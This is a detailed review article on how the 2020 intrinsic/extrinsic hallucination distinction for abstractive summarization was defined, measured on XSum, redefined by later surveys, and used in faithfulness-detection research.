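# Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination: how the 2020 distinction by Shashi Narayan and colleagues influenced later research

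## The 2020 study that drew the distinction

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of unsupported content in computer-written summaries of news articles. In their usage, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article does not contain. Researchers later applied both terms to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and changed their meaning.

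Extractive summarization programs select sentences from a document and join them together. Abstractive programs compose new sentences, as a human summarizer would, so they can also write things the document doesn't support. A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source document and factual if it agrees with the facts. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but not factual, while one that adds a correct date missing from the article is factual but not faithful. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) had already used "faithfulness" in this sense. The word "hallucination" came from machine translation research where, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), it first meant a translation unrelated to its source text.

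### The authors and their dataset

Joshua Maynez and Shashi Narayan contributed equally as first authors, and Bernd Bohnet and Ryan McDonald were their co-authors. All four worked at Google Research. Narayan posted the preprint on 2 May 2020, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper at its annual conference that July. The whole team drew the distinction, but Narayan had an unusually long connection with the study's materials. According to Narayan's profile page at Google, Narayan joined the company from the language-processing group at Edinburgh, after working with Shay Cohen and Mirella Lapata. Those three had built the dataset used in the 2020 study, and Narayan had also co-written the papers behind three of the four summarizers that human judges evaluated in the study.

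The dataset is XSum, short for "extreme summarization". Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's own author, which was easy to extract because the BBC's web pages mark it with a separate tag. The introduction, averaging 23 words, became the "summary", and the rest of the article, averaging 431 words, became the "document". About 36% of the distinct words in the summaries and 83% of the pairs of adjacent words do not occur in the document. For single words, the figure in comparable datasets from CNN and the Daily Mail is 17%. A program that copies sentences therefore does badly on XSum, as the researchers intended.

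Maynez and colleagues chose XSum partly because its one-sentence summaries are easier for people to check than paragraphs, and partly because it forces a system to compose its own text. They also argued that if hallucination is a problem here, it must be a problem for longer summaries, which are harder to write. Later studies did find the problem in longer summaries, but less of it. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) found factual errors in 92% of the model summaries it examined on XSum but in 43% of those on CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries are longer and systems can copy more. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) also found a gap, with human judges giving a summarizer called Brio an average faithfulness score of 0.94 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.58 on XSum. The percentages below come only from XSum, so they may not hold for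 less demanding datasets.

### The definitions, and an article about Zac Goldsmith

Under the 2020 definition, a summary is hallucinated if it contains at least one span of words that the source does not support. Paraphrases of the source and anything a reader could infer from it count as supported. The quality of the writing does not matter, and at this stage neither does whether the unsupported words are true.

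Maynez and colleagues then sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations result from "synthesizing content using the information present in the input document". Extrinsic hallucinations, as formally defined, "ignore the source material altogether". The paper's introduction defines them more loosely, as information the model adds that a reader could not directly infer from the source, and this definition fits the examples better.

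Their running example is a BBC story about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of Parliament who had just won the party's primary for the London mayoral election. The journalist wrote in the opening sentence that Goldsmith would contest "the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". XSum uses that sentence as the summary and leaves it out of the document, which therefore begins with "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP". The document then gives the result of the primary and mentions Labour's Sadiq Khan as the likely main rival, but it never gives the year of the election.

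One system opened its summary with "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith". The article mentions London, the mayoralty and Goldsmith's candidacy, but does not confirm that he was a *former* candidate. The phrase is an intrinsic hallucination because the system combined material from the article into a claim that the article did not support. Another system made the same kind of error with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan".

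A third system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The article mentions UKIP, a rival party, but no one named Nigel, so the name is extrinsic. (UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, and the model had presumably learned the association from other articles in its training data.) A fourth system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but still extrinsic because the year is not in the document. The same summary also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking the Labour nomination. Only one of the five systems produced a sentence without errors: "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election."

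The first of these cases shows that a summary can contain an intrinsic hallucination without contradicting the source. The summary only has to use the source's material to make a claim that the source does not support. Later surveys counted only contradictions as intrinsic, and *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) even attributes this narrower definition to the 2020 paper.

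A factual hallucination is unsupported content that is true, and it can be either intrinsic or extrinsic. In the paper's intrinsic example, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" combines them in a way the article does not support, but the result is true.

The team also proposed a different cause for each type. Most of the systems had an encoder, which turns the article into an internal representation, and a decoder, which writes the summary from that representation word by word. A poor representation would leave the system unable to draw inferences across the whole article, so it would combine pieces of it wrongly. A decoder that takes too little from the article would behave like a general language model, continuing with whatever usually comes next in similar text, and would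 bring in outside material. Training did little to discourage either failure, because it rewarded a system for giving high probability to each word of the human summary, whether or not the article supported that word.

### What the annotators found

The team randomly selected 500 articles from XSum's test set and paired each with five summaries, four by models and one by the journalist. Of the four models, PTGEN was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article. TCONVS2S was a convolutional network that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata had introduced together with XSum. TRANS2S was a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, trained only on XSum. BERTS2S had the same design but started from BERT, a Google model already trained on a large body of general text. The team left out a fifth system, GPT-TUNED, because it did poorly on automatic scores.

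Three annotators fluent in English judged each of the 2,500 pairs after training for the task and completing two pilot rounds. The team told them to ignore the summary's quality, mark every span that the article did not support, and label each span intrinsic or extrinsic. The totals include a summary only if all three annotators gave the same label to at least one of its words. Agreement was substantial, with Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) between 0.67 and 0.73. The team released the labels, which later benchmarks call XSumFaith and which *Thomson* (2026) still uses to test models.

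The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer. Its last two columns come from a second round of annotation, on truth.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Extrinsic, but summary true | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 | 27.3 |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 | 26.9 |
| TRANS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 | 25.3 |
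| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 | 34.7 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | – | – |

BERTS2S was the best of the automatic systems, but 16.9% of its summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination and 64.1% an extrinsic one. These rates describe the technology of 2018 to 2020. By contrast, *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) found that summaries from the models it tested were about as factually accurate as high-quality human ones.

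The odd result is in the last row, where professional journalists had a higher rate of extrinsic hallucination, 73.1%, than any of the machines. A BBC introduction gives the full name, job title, place and date, so the paragraphs below it don't need to repeat them. Once XSum's makers had cut the introduction off, those details, though not made up, had no support in the remaining text. The "2016" in the Goldsmith story is an example. In a keynote on hallucination, McKeown (2024) called XSum "the worst offender" among news datasets for this reason.

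The systems' extrinsic scores reflect the dataset at least as much as the systems themselves. The systems were trained on about 204,000 pairs of articles and reference summaries. Judging by the sample, most of those summaries contained details that could not be inferred from the article. A system that imitates them learns to supply a first name or a date even when the article doesn't give one.

Intrinsic hallucinations are harder to attribute to the data. The journalists' rate was 7.4%, significantly different from that of every system, and the systems' rates ranged from 16.9% to 19.9%. Maynez and colleagues took this as a sign that the systems did not understand documents as wholes. They pointed to PTGEN, which had the lowest extrinsic rate because of its copying mechanism but the highest intrinsic rate. Their account of the two causes would predict this pattern, but it is weak evidence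 because the intrinsic differences among the four systems were not statistically significant.

Counting summaries also makes PTGEN look better than counting words does. Its unsupported spans, intrinsic and extrinsic combined, averaged 8.5 words, against 6.1 for BERTS2S. The annotators marked 12,075 of PTGEN's words as extrinsic and 9,302 of BERTS2S's, even though the two systems had nearly the same share of affected summaries.

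### The case for true additions

Maynez and colleagues argued that machines should be free to add information that is not in the source document, as journalists often do, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Hallucinations, they wrote, "are acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. People who write summaries draw on what they already know, and readers often benefit. Writing a lively sports report takes an understanding of the game, and summarizing for a particular audience takes some knowledge of that audience.

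How much this permission matters in practice depends on how often the additions are true, which the second round of annotation was designed to measure. It left out the journalists' summaries, which the team presumed to be factual, and covered the 1,869 machine summaries with at least one marked hallucination. (That is 93% of the machine summaries and more than the roughly 1,530 that meet the table's unanimous standard, so a mark from fewer than three annotators was apparently enough.) Three annotators judged each summary true or false using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary passed only if they found supporting evidence for everything in it.

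The paper's main finding is that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Of the summaries BERTS2S generated, 26.9% were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true, so about a third were acceptable even by the looser standard that accepts both.

One sentence in the paper makes BERTS2S look slightly worse than it was. It reports that 6.6% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were factual, compared with 2.2% of PTGEN's, which seems to imply that 93.4% of BERTS2S's were wrong. The full results in the appendix show that both figures are percentages of all 500 summaries per system. Since 64.1% of BERTS2S's summaries had an extrinsic hallucination, about 10% of those (6.6 out of 64.1) were factual and just under 90% were erroneous. The erroneous share was about 97% for PTGEN and roughly 94% across all four systems. The paper's main finding therefore still holds, but its separate statement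 that over 90% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were erroneous is slightly too strong.

A more serious limitation is that the annotators gave only one verdict per summary. A summary with a correct "2016" and an invented "Zac Goldwin" counts as false, and the correct date is not counted separately. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) noted this in *Hallucinated but Factual!* when they tried to reuse the labels for individual names and dates. The 2020 study therefore showed that summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were rarely entirely true, but the share of individual additions that were true could have been much higher.

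### Testing automatic measures

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so the team also tested whether a program could do the checking. Summaries were usually scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. An inaccurate summary can still score well on this measure. The sentence about Nigel Goldsmith's election as mayor scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, which compares single words, while PTGEN's average was 30.

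One alternative was entailment, in which the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. The team trained a version of BERT on a standard collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment, then used it to estimate the probability that an article entailed its summary. Another alternative was question answering. One program generated questions and answers from the summary, and a second answered the same questions from the article. If the summary was faithful, the answers should match.

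The team compared each score with the human judgments using Spearman's correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. Entailment had a correlation of 0.431 with the faithfulness judgments, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.044 for question answering, the lowest. All the measures did worse on factuality, where entailment's correlation was 0.264, as one would expect of a method that uses only the article and the summary.

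The failure of question answering surprised the team, who suggested several reasons for it, including that a question can easily miss the error in a summary. From a garbled summary about the collapse of a coal mine, the program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed. The answer, coal, matched the article, but the question did not test the rest of the sentence. The low score probably reflects this particular set-up more than the general idea, because *TRUE* (2022), which compared later metrics across 11 datasets, found that question-based and entailment-based methods both performed well.

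Entailment also had some practical use. When the team used the classifier to pick the best of the four machine summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. But Maynez and colleagues warned against relying on the entailment score alone, because it does not compare the summary with a human one and so does not measure whether the summary is any good. An article entails any sentence copied from it, so a program that always returned the first sentence would score extremely well without having summarized anything. They therefore recommended using the score together with a measure like ROUGE.

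## How surveys changed the definitions

Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations by where the material came from, but the surveys that spread the two terms through the field classified hallucinations by their logical relation to the source. Under the survey definition, intrinsic content contradicts the source, while extrinsic content is anything the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two definitions often agree, because a program that garbles an article often contradicts it, but some of the 2020 paper's own examples fall into different categories under the two definitions.

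The logical version of the distinction appeared within about a year. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a survey from the Harbin Institute of Technology, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) divided errors into facts that contradict the source and facts that are "neutral" to it. "Neutral" comes from entailment research, where a pair of texts is labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Huang and colleagues wrote that Maynez and colleagues call the contradictions "intrinsic hallucination", but didn't mention that the 2020 definition was different.

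Their main example is a report of an earthquake "north of the city of Lucca". A faulty summary places it in central Italy and adds at least seven deaths and more than 100 injuries. They label "central" intrinsic because it contradicts "north", and the casualties extrinsic because the article does not report any. Both labels are debatable. Lucca is in Tuscany, which Italy's statistics office counts as central Italy, so an earthquake north of the city could still be in central Italy. The article also mentions "no immediate reports of injuries", which is hard to reconcile with more than 100 injuries but does not quite rule them out.

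Huang and colleagues give a second example that is closer to the 2020 definition than to their own. From "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football", a model produces "Jenny likes playing football". They call this intrinsic and attribute it to the model's misunderstanding of the source. But Jenny could like both, so the output doesn't contradict the source. It only recombines the source's material into an unsupported claim.

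Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, combine the two tests. They define an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source because the system wrongly combined information from it, and an extrinsic error as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. They attribute both definitions to the 2020 paper. Read literally, these definitions leave no category for an error that contradicts the source by using outside information.

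### One definition for many tasks

The most influential version came from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Their *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2023, covered summarization, dialogue, question answering, translation and data-to-text generation, in which a program describes a table or database record in words. They cited Maynez and colleagues, among others, for the two categories, then defined intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source and extrinsic hallucination as output that cannot be verified from the source.

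The source varies with the task. In a hotel-booking dialogue, it is a record that lists the Pickwick Hotel's prices as moderate. A reply that gives the price range as "high" is an intrinsic hallucination, and one that places the hotel in San Diego is extrinsic. In data-to-text generation, the source might be a basketball table showing 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets. Giving their wins and losses as "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination, and claiming that they have won two straight games is extrinsic.

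Ji and colleagues took their translation example, a Chinese sentence about Mike going to a bookstore, from *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020). That paper came out six months after the study by Maynez and colleagues and kept the wording of its definitions almost unchanged. But Zhou and colleagues labeled the wrong name "Jerry" intrinsic, although it does not appear in the Chinese sentence, whereas Maynez and colleagues had called "Nigel" extrinsic because that name was not in the source. Examples were therefore already being classified differently before the surveys changed the wording of the definitions. This had little effect at the time, since Zhou and colleagues gave the two definitions only as illustrations and did not label the types in their data.

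Ji and colleagues were not entirely consistent either. In a passage on future metrics, they call a string of words intrinsic if it is "wrong or nonsensical" and extrinsic if it does not exist in the source. A wrong date that is not in the source would fit both definitions.

Later authors mostly adopted the contradiction version, as in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). Some credit Ji and colleagues with the distinction itself. *HalluLens* (2025) refers to the survey's "original categorizations", and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) states that Ji and colleagues "originally formulated" the distinction.

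### The same phrases under both definitions

The table applies both definitions to phrases from the 2020 paper and the surveys. The Ebola examples refer to a passage that Li and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both use. In it, the US Food and Drug Administration approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. Labels marked "inferred" follow from the wording of the definitions; the researchers did not assign them.

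| Phrase in the output | What the source has | 2020 definition | Survey definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nigel" Goldsmith | Zac Goldsmith | Extrinsic | Intrinsic (inferred) |
| "Former London mayoral candidate" | No confirmation | Intrinsic | Extrinsic (inferred) |
| "2016" election | No year | Extrinsic | Extrinsic (inferred) |
| Vaccine approved in "2021" | Approved in 2019 | Extrinsic (inferred) | Intrinsic |
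| Vaccine approved in "2014" | Approved in 2019, outbreak in 2014 | Intrinsic (inferred) | Intrinsic |

"Nigel" changes from extrinsic to intrinsic because it contradicts the article, which gives the candidate's name as Zac. This assumes that both names refer to the same man. If a reader thinks Nigel Goldsmith is someone else, the name stays extrinsic because the article contains nothing about him.

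"Former London mayoral candidate" moves the other way, from intrinsic to extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues wrote only that the article "does not confirm" it, which is how the surveys describe extrinsic content. Arguably, "former" does contradict the article, because a man who has just won his party's nomination is a current candidate. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which the 2020 paper also labels intrinsic, is a clearer example. The article identifies Boris Johnson as the current mayor, and Maynez and colleagues again wrote only that it does not confirm the claim about Khan.

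Ji and colleagues used the date "2021" as an example of intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. But the date does not appear in the source, and Maynez and colleagues treated terms "not introduced in the document" as extrinsic. However, the label depends on how many words an annotator marks. An annotator who marked the whole phrase "approved in 2021" could argue that it misrepresents the approval described in the source, which would make it intrinsic under the 2020 definition too.

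At least one later team classified such cases by the 2020 definitions. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people insert single errors into news summaries, producing 889 pairs of original and altered versions. They called an error intrinsic if it used information from the article and extrinsic if it added information that was not there. One annotator changed "homegrown" to "foreign" in a sentence about soccer clubs trying to fill a quota of homegrown players. Ma and colleagues label this error extrinsic, although it contradicts the article and would be intrinsic under the survey definition. Another annotator raised the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million. This error counts as intrinsic because the number 250 appears in the article, where it is the weight of some cocaine in kilograms.

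The 2020 results also show that the two definitions differ on more than a few awkward examples. Annotators judging whether summaries were true were told to count any summary that contradicted its article as false. But the appendix to Maynez and colleagues implies that, for about 22 of the 2,000 machine summaries, annotators unanimously marked an intrinsic hallucination and unanimously judged the summary true. If they followed their instructions, none of those 22 contradicted its article, so their intrinsic hallucinations become extrinsic under the survey definition. These are about 6% of the summaries with a unanimous intrinsic label. The full share that would change type is probably higher, because some false claims, such as the one about Khan, don't contradict the article either.

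### True additions and the case of question answering

Ji and colleagues kept the 2020 separation of faithfulness from factuality, explicitly preferring the usage of Maynez and colleagues because they found it clearer. Some researchers had treated the source as the "fact" against which to check an output, which makes the two words mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues also agreed that extrinsic content is not always wrong and can add useful background. But they noted that most researchers treat it with caution because nobody can verify it from the source, which increases the risk of factual errors.

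The new definition changed how true additions could be classified, including "President Obama", which was intrinsic under the 2020 definition. Under the new one, intrinsic content has to contradict the source, so it can be true only when the source is wrong. When the source is accurate, every factual hallucination is extrinsic.

Question answering did not fit this scheme well, because a question such as "dow jones industrial average please?" contains almost nothing for an answer to be faithful to. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that the task had no standard definition of hallucination, and wrote that research on the task mainly dealt with intrinsic hallucination "where the source is the world knowledge". In their example, a system describes the Dow Jones as an index of 30 major US stock indexes. They call this error intrinsic because it conflicts with Wikipedia, which describes the Dow Jones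 as covering 30 prominent companies.

If the source is world knowledge, every factual error contradicts the source, so faithfulness and factuality are no longer distinct. Ji and colleagues partly avoided this by using particular Wikipedia pages in their examples, so that an answer could still be extrinsic if the pages did not cover it. But a true sentence could then be faithful to world knowledge and extrinsic to the pages a system had retrieved. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* later addressed this kind of ambiguity by proposing that researchers specify what counts as true for a task, which part of that the model can see, and which information takes priority when sources conflict.

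### What the change gained and lost

The survey definition is easier to apply across tasks. The 2020 test depends on whether an output reuses the source's material, which works reasonably well for a news summary but is awkward for a translation, which shares few or no words with its source. Even for summaries, the 2020 test can be hard to apply. Ma and colleagues found that people asked to write an extrinsic error often used a word that was in the article. Ma and colleagues also did not classify pronoun errors as intrinsic or extrinsic, because the right type was generally ambiguous.

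The distinction also matches the three labels of entailment research. A source entails faithful content, contradicts intrinsic hallucinations and is neutral toward extrinsic ones, so a program trained on those labels could sort hallucinations automatically. However, Huang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both reported that existing metrics gave one score for both types. The match is also imperfect. Ji and colleagues pointed out that "Putin is president" might be judged either to entail "Putin is U.S. president" or to be neutral toward it, even though "U.S." is unsupported.

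The 2020 data are another reason not to treat contradiction as a proxy for the original intrinsic category. Maynez and colleagues' entailment classifier found contradictions in 33.0% of the summaries by TCONVS2S, the convolutional system, the highest rate of any system. But human annotators found that the same system had the second-lowest rate of intrinsic hallucination and the highest rate of extrinsic hallucination. This evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier was not ideal for whole articles.

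The survey definition loses a clue to the cause of an error. A program that dates the Ebola approval to 2014 has probably confused two dates in the passage, while one that writes 2021 has taken the year from outside the passage. The surveys class both errors as intrinsic, but the two seem to need different remedies. Huang and colleagues suggested reducing extrinsic errors by requiring the names and quotations in a summary to appear in the article. This rule would block "Nigel", which is intrinsic under their own definition, but would not prevent the error about Jenny and the football. The rule depends on where the material came from, as the 2020 categories did. However, the evidence linking each type to a particular fault in the model was weak, so the lost clue was promising but not an established way to diagnose errors.

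### Van Deemter's criticism

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, argued that the survey definition is also logically too coarse. Suppose a data-to-text system is given three facts: x is a restaurant, it serves Italian food, and its prices are low. Van Deemter asked whether each possible output follows from the input, and whether the input follows from the output.

| Output | Follows from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Label under Ji and colleagues' definition |
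|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Yes | No | None |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | No | Yes | Extrinsic |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | No | No | Extrinsic |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | No, it contradicts it | No | Intrinsic |

The sentence about an affordable veggie Italian restaurant keeps all the information in the input and adds that the restaurant is veggie, while "x is a veggie restaurant" adds the same claim but omits the cuisine and price. Ji and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between them, although they could mislead a customer in different ways. It also has no label for "x is an Italian restaurant", which omits the price. Van Deemter proposed classifying outputs by whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. If neither follows from the other, a further check determines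 whether they contradict each other. Self-contradictory outputs ("a veggie steak restaurant") and empty ones ("Italian or not") get their own categories.

A defender of the survey could reply that leaving something out is not hallucinating, and that a separate measure can cover omissions. The complaint is also weaker for summaries, which are supposed to leave things out. Van Deemter accepted that the full scheme applies only when a system's task is to express everything in its input, and that for summarization the second question needs "nontrivial modification".

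The proposal shares some limits with the survey definition. Classical logic takes no account of topic, so "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant". Automating it would also require software that can tell what follows from what in ordinary, vague language, for example whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C. Van Deemter thought this might be beyond the entailment systems of the time.

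## Detecting unsupported content and separating true additions from false ones

Early automatic metrics gave one score for both types of hallucination, and by late 2021 researchers had merged the types in the test data as well. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) converted six datasets of human-checked summaries to a common format. One was XSumFaith, which contains the labels from the 2020 study. They marked each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article, and either type of hallucination made a summary inconsistent. They counted extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent because Maynez and colleagues had found that most were false. They thus applied a finding about four summarizers as a general rule. Under that rule, the BBC's own introduction to the Goldsmith story would count as inconsistent because it gives the year of the election.

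### Comparing metrics by type of error

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) again separated errors by type to see which ones the metrics were missing. Its benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine datasets of summaries checked for factual errors, including XSumFaith, all based on articles from XSum or CNN/Daily Mail. A 2023 revision of the paper added metrics that use ChatGPT.

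Four of the datasets had detailed enough labels to sort errors by type. Tang and colleagues stayed close to the 2020 definitions, which depend on where the words came from. They also separated errors in noun phrases (who or what) from errors in predicates (what happened). In one extrinsic noun-phrase error, a summary reports that a "magnitude-7.5 earthquake" stopped shale gas drilling in Lancashire.

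They then measured each metric's recall, the share of faulty summaries that it flags as inconsistent, whether or not it identifies the type of error. Each summary in this test contained only one type of error, so recall shows how often a metric detects that type. The table gives recall for noun-phrase errors, in percent.

| Metric | Method | CNN/Daily Mail, intrinsic | CNN/Daily Mail, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic |
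|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 56.3 | 79.1 | 66.8 | 55.1 |
| QuestEval | Question answering | 62.8 | 72.3 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment | 66.1 | 81.8 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment | 62.8 | 76.4 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| ChatGPT-ZS | Yes-or-no prompt | 56.3 | 63.2 | 83.2 | 74.2 |

Tang and colleagues found that on CNN/Daily Mail, all nine metrics they tested had higher recall for extrinsic noun-phrase errors than for intrinsic ones. On XSum, they left out DAE because it was trained on XSumFaith's labels. Six of the other eight metrics, including QAFactEval, had higher recall for the intrinsic errors there, though some of the differences were small. Neither type is therefore easier to detect in general. The results probably differ because CNN/Daily Mail summaries copy a lot from the articles, which makes a new name stand out, while XSum summaries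 reword so much that metrics give even the consistent ones low scores.

A detector can also achieve high recall by flagging too much. ChatGPT-ZS had high recall on XSum, but its balanced accuracy there, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, was only 60% to 69%. Guessing would give 50%, so it must have rejected many consistent summaries. The exact figures are also dated, since about 90% of the summaries in the comparison by type came from systems that were already behind the best of 2022.

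### How far annotators agree

These comparisons depend on the labels. Tang and colleagues list a kappa of 0.80 for XSumFaith, one of the highest agreement figures in their collection. That figure apparently comes from Laban and colleagues, who did their own agreement calculations for the datasets. The 2020 paper's figures, 0.67 to 0.73, were for labeling every word as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, which is probably harder than judging whether a summary is consistent.

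Annotators who agree within one project may still disagree with those in another. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that were labelled consistent in one dataset and inconsistent in another. In 98 of these cases, the two datasets were XSumFaith and FRANK. Tang and colleagues do not report how many duplicates had matching labels, so the rate of disagreement cannot be calculated from their paper. They settled all 100 cases by their own judgment.

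XSumFaith and FRANK also gave very different mixes of error types for the same systems' summaries, especially in the shares of extrinsic noun-phrase errors and intrinsic predicate errors. Some of this difference arose because Tang and colleagues had to convert FRANK's categories into these types. For example, they counted all of FRANK's "entity errors" as extrinsic, then found on inspection that some were intrinsic. They therefore left FRANK out of the comparison of metrics by error type.

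Projects that used the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from the start also found different proportions of these errors. Two other datasets in the collection, Goyal'21 and CLIFF, cover summaries by BART, a pretrained model from Facebook. Goyal'21 has a larger share of intrinsic errors, and CLIFF has a larger share of extrinsic noun-phrase errors. The samples were small, so chance may explain part of the difference.

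Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. They asked crowd workers whether XSum summaries contained intrinsic or extrinsic errors, using the terms in nearly the 2020 sense. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers' agreement was 0.56 for extrinsic errors and only 0.19 for intrinsic ones. The test covered just 100 summaries, and the workers had less preparation than the 2020 annotators. Still, the survey definition can't have caused the disagreement, because the workers did not use it. People seem to find it much easier to notice new information than to agree that information has been misrepresented.

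The types did prove useful for repairing summaries. Liu and colleagues' workers mostly fixed extrinsic errors by deleting something and intrinsic errors by replacing something. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, tried replacement on extrinsic errors. Their program replaced names and numbers that weren't in the article with others of the same kind that were. Among 95 changed summaries that human judges checked, the share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but the share with intrinsic hallucinations rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. Overall, the share of faithful summaries rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. In a summary about the death of Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, the program changed his correct age, 87, to 39, replacing a true extrinsic addition with a false intrinsic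 one.

### A detector for true additions

Avoiding that mistake requires a way to tell which additions are true. Cao and colleagues built a detector that does this only for entities such as names, places, dates and numbers. They and three graduate students first labeled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries that BART had written for XSum articles. They used Wikipedia and Google Search to check the entities that the articles did not support. The articles supported 1,921 entities. Another 441 were true additions, and 421 were additions that were false or that the annotators could not confirm. The remaining 55 were intrinsic hallucinations in the 2020 sense, which Cao and colleagues discarded to focus on extrinsic ones.

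One summary reports that a chameleon "found in a Cardiff park" has been put down. The article names the park but not the city, so "Cardiff" is a true addition. The detector handles it as follows:

1. It hides the word "Cardiff" in the summary.
2. A language model that sees only the rest of the summary estimates how probable "Cardiff" is in the gap. This is the prior probability.
3. A second model, trained on XSum to fill such gaps, makes the same estimate with the article in view. This is the posterior probability. For an entity made of several pieces, both models multiply the probabilities of the successive pieces.
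4. The detector checks whether the entity appears in the article.
5. It looks up the 20 labeled entities whose values on these three measures are most similar and goes by their labels. One classifier of this kind decides whether the entity is hallucinated, and another decides whether it is true.

The method assumes that the article will not make a false entity much more probable. On average, the posterior probability was 0.76 for entities that the article supported, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones.

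An article can raise the probability of a name it doesn't contain because the model also draws on knowledge from training. Cao and colleagues found that much of this knowledge came from XSum's training articles. When they trained the second model on CNN/Daily Mail instead, it assigned many true additions a low probability. The detector therefore measures how well an addition fits the model's training text, without checking it against an outside record of the facts. It could classify a falsehood that the training articles repeat as true, or a recent fact as false.

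The detector correctly judged whether held-out entities were true 90.95% of the time. A simple word-overlap check, which treats every entity missing from the article as false, scored 81.25%. These accuracy figures somewhat overstate the detector's advantage, because about 85% of the labeled entities were true, counting those the article supported, and a program that called everything true would also have beaten word overlap. Macro F1 is a better measure because it gives true and false entities equal weight, and on it the detector scored 81.8 against 74.2 for word overlap. The detector was barely better than word overlap at deciding whether an entity was hallucinated at all (93.09% against 92.93%).

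The detector's results were weaker when it had to separate supported entities, true additions and false additions. Only 61% of the entities it classified as true additions were true additions, and it identified 56% of the false additions. That might be good enough for training a summarizer, where a noisy signal can still help, but not for telling a reader which details to trust. Cao and colleagues trained a summarizer with a penalty for entities that the detector classified as false. The share of true entities, as measured by the same detector, rose from 82.8% to 90.1%. Scores on two independent metrics rose less, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

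*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* later compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty, some of which also contrast probabilities with and without the input. The measures' association with hallucination varied widely between tasks and models and was often weak, which is further reason for caution about using probabilities this way.

### Half true, or over 90% false?

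About half of the additions in Cao and colleagues' sample were true (441 of 862). This is compatible with the 2020 figure of over 90% erroneous, because the 2020 figure is for whole summaries, while Cao and colleagues counted single entities. If a summary contains three additions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. So 87.5% of such summaries would count as erroneous, even though half of the additions are true.

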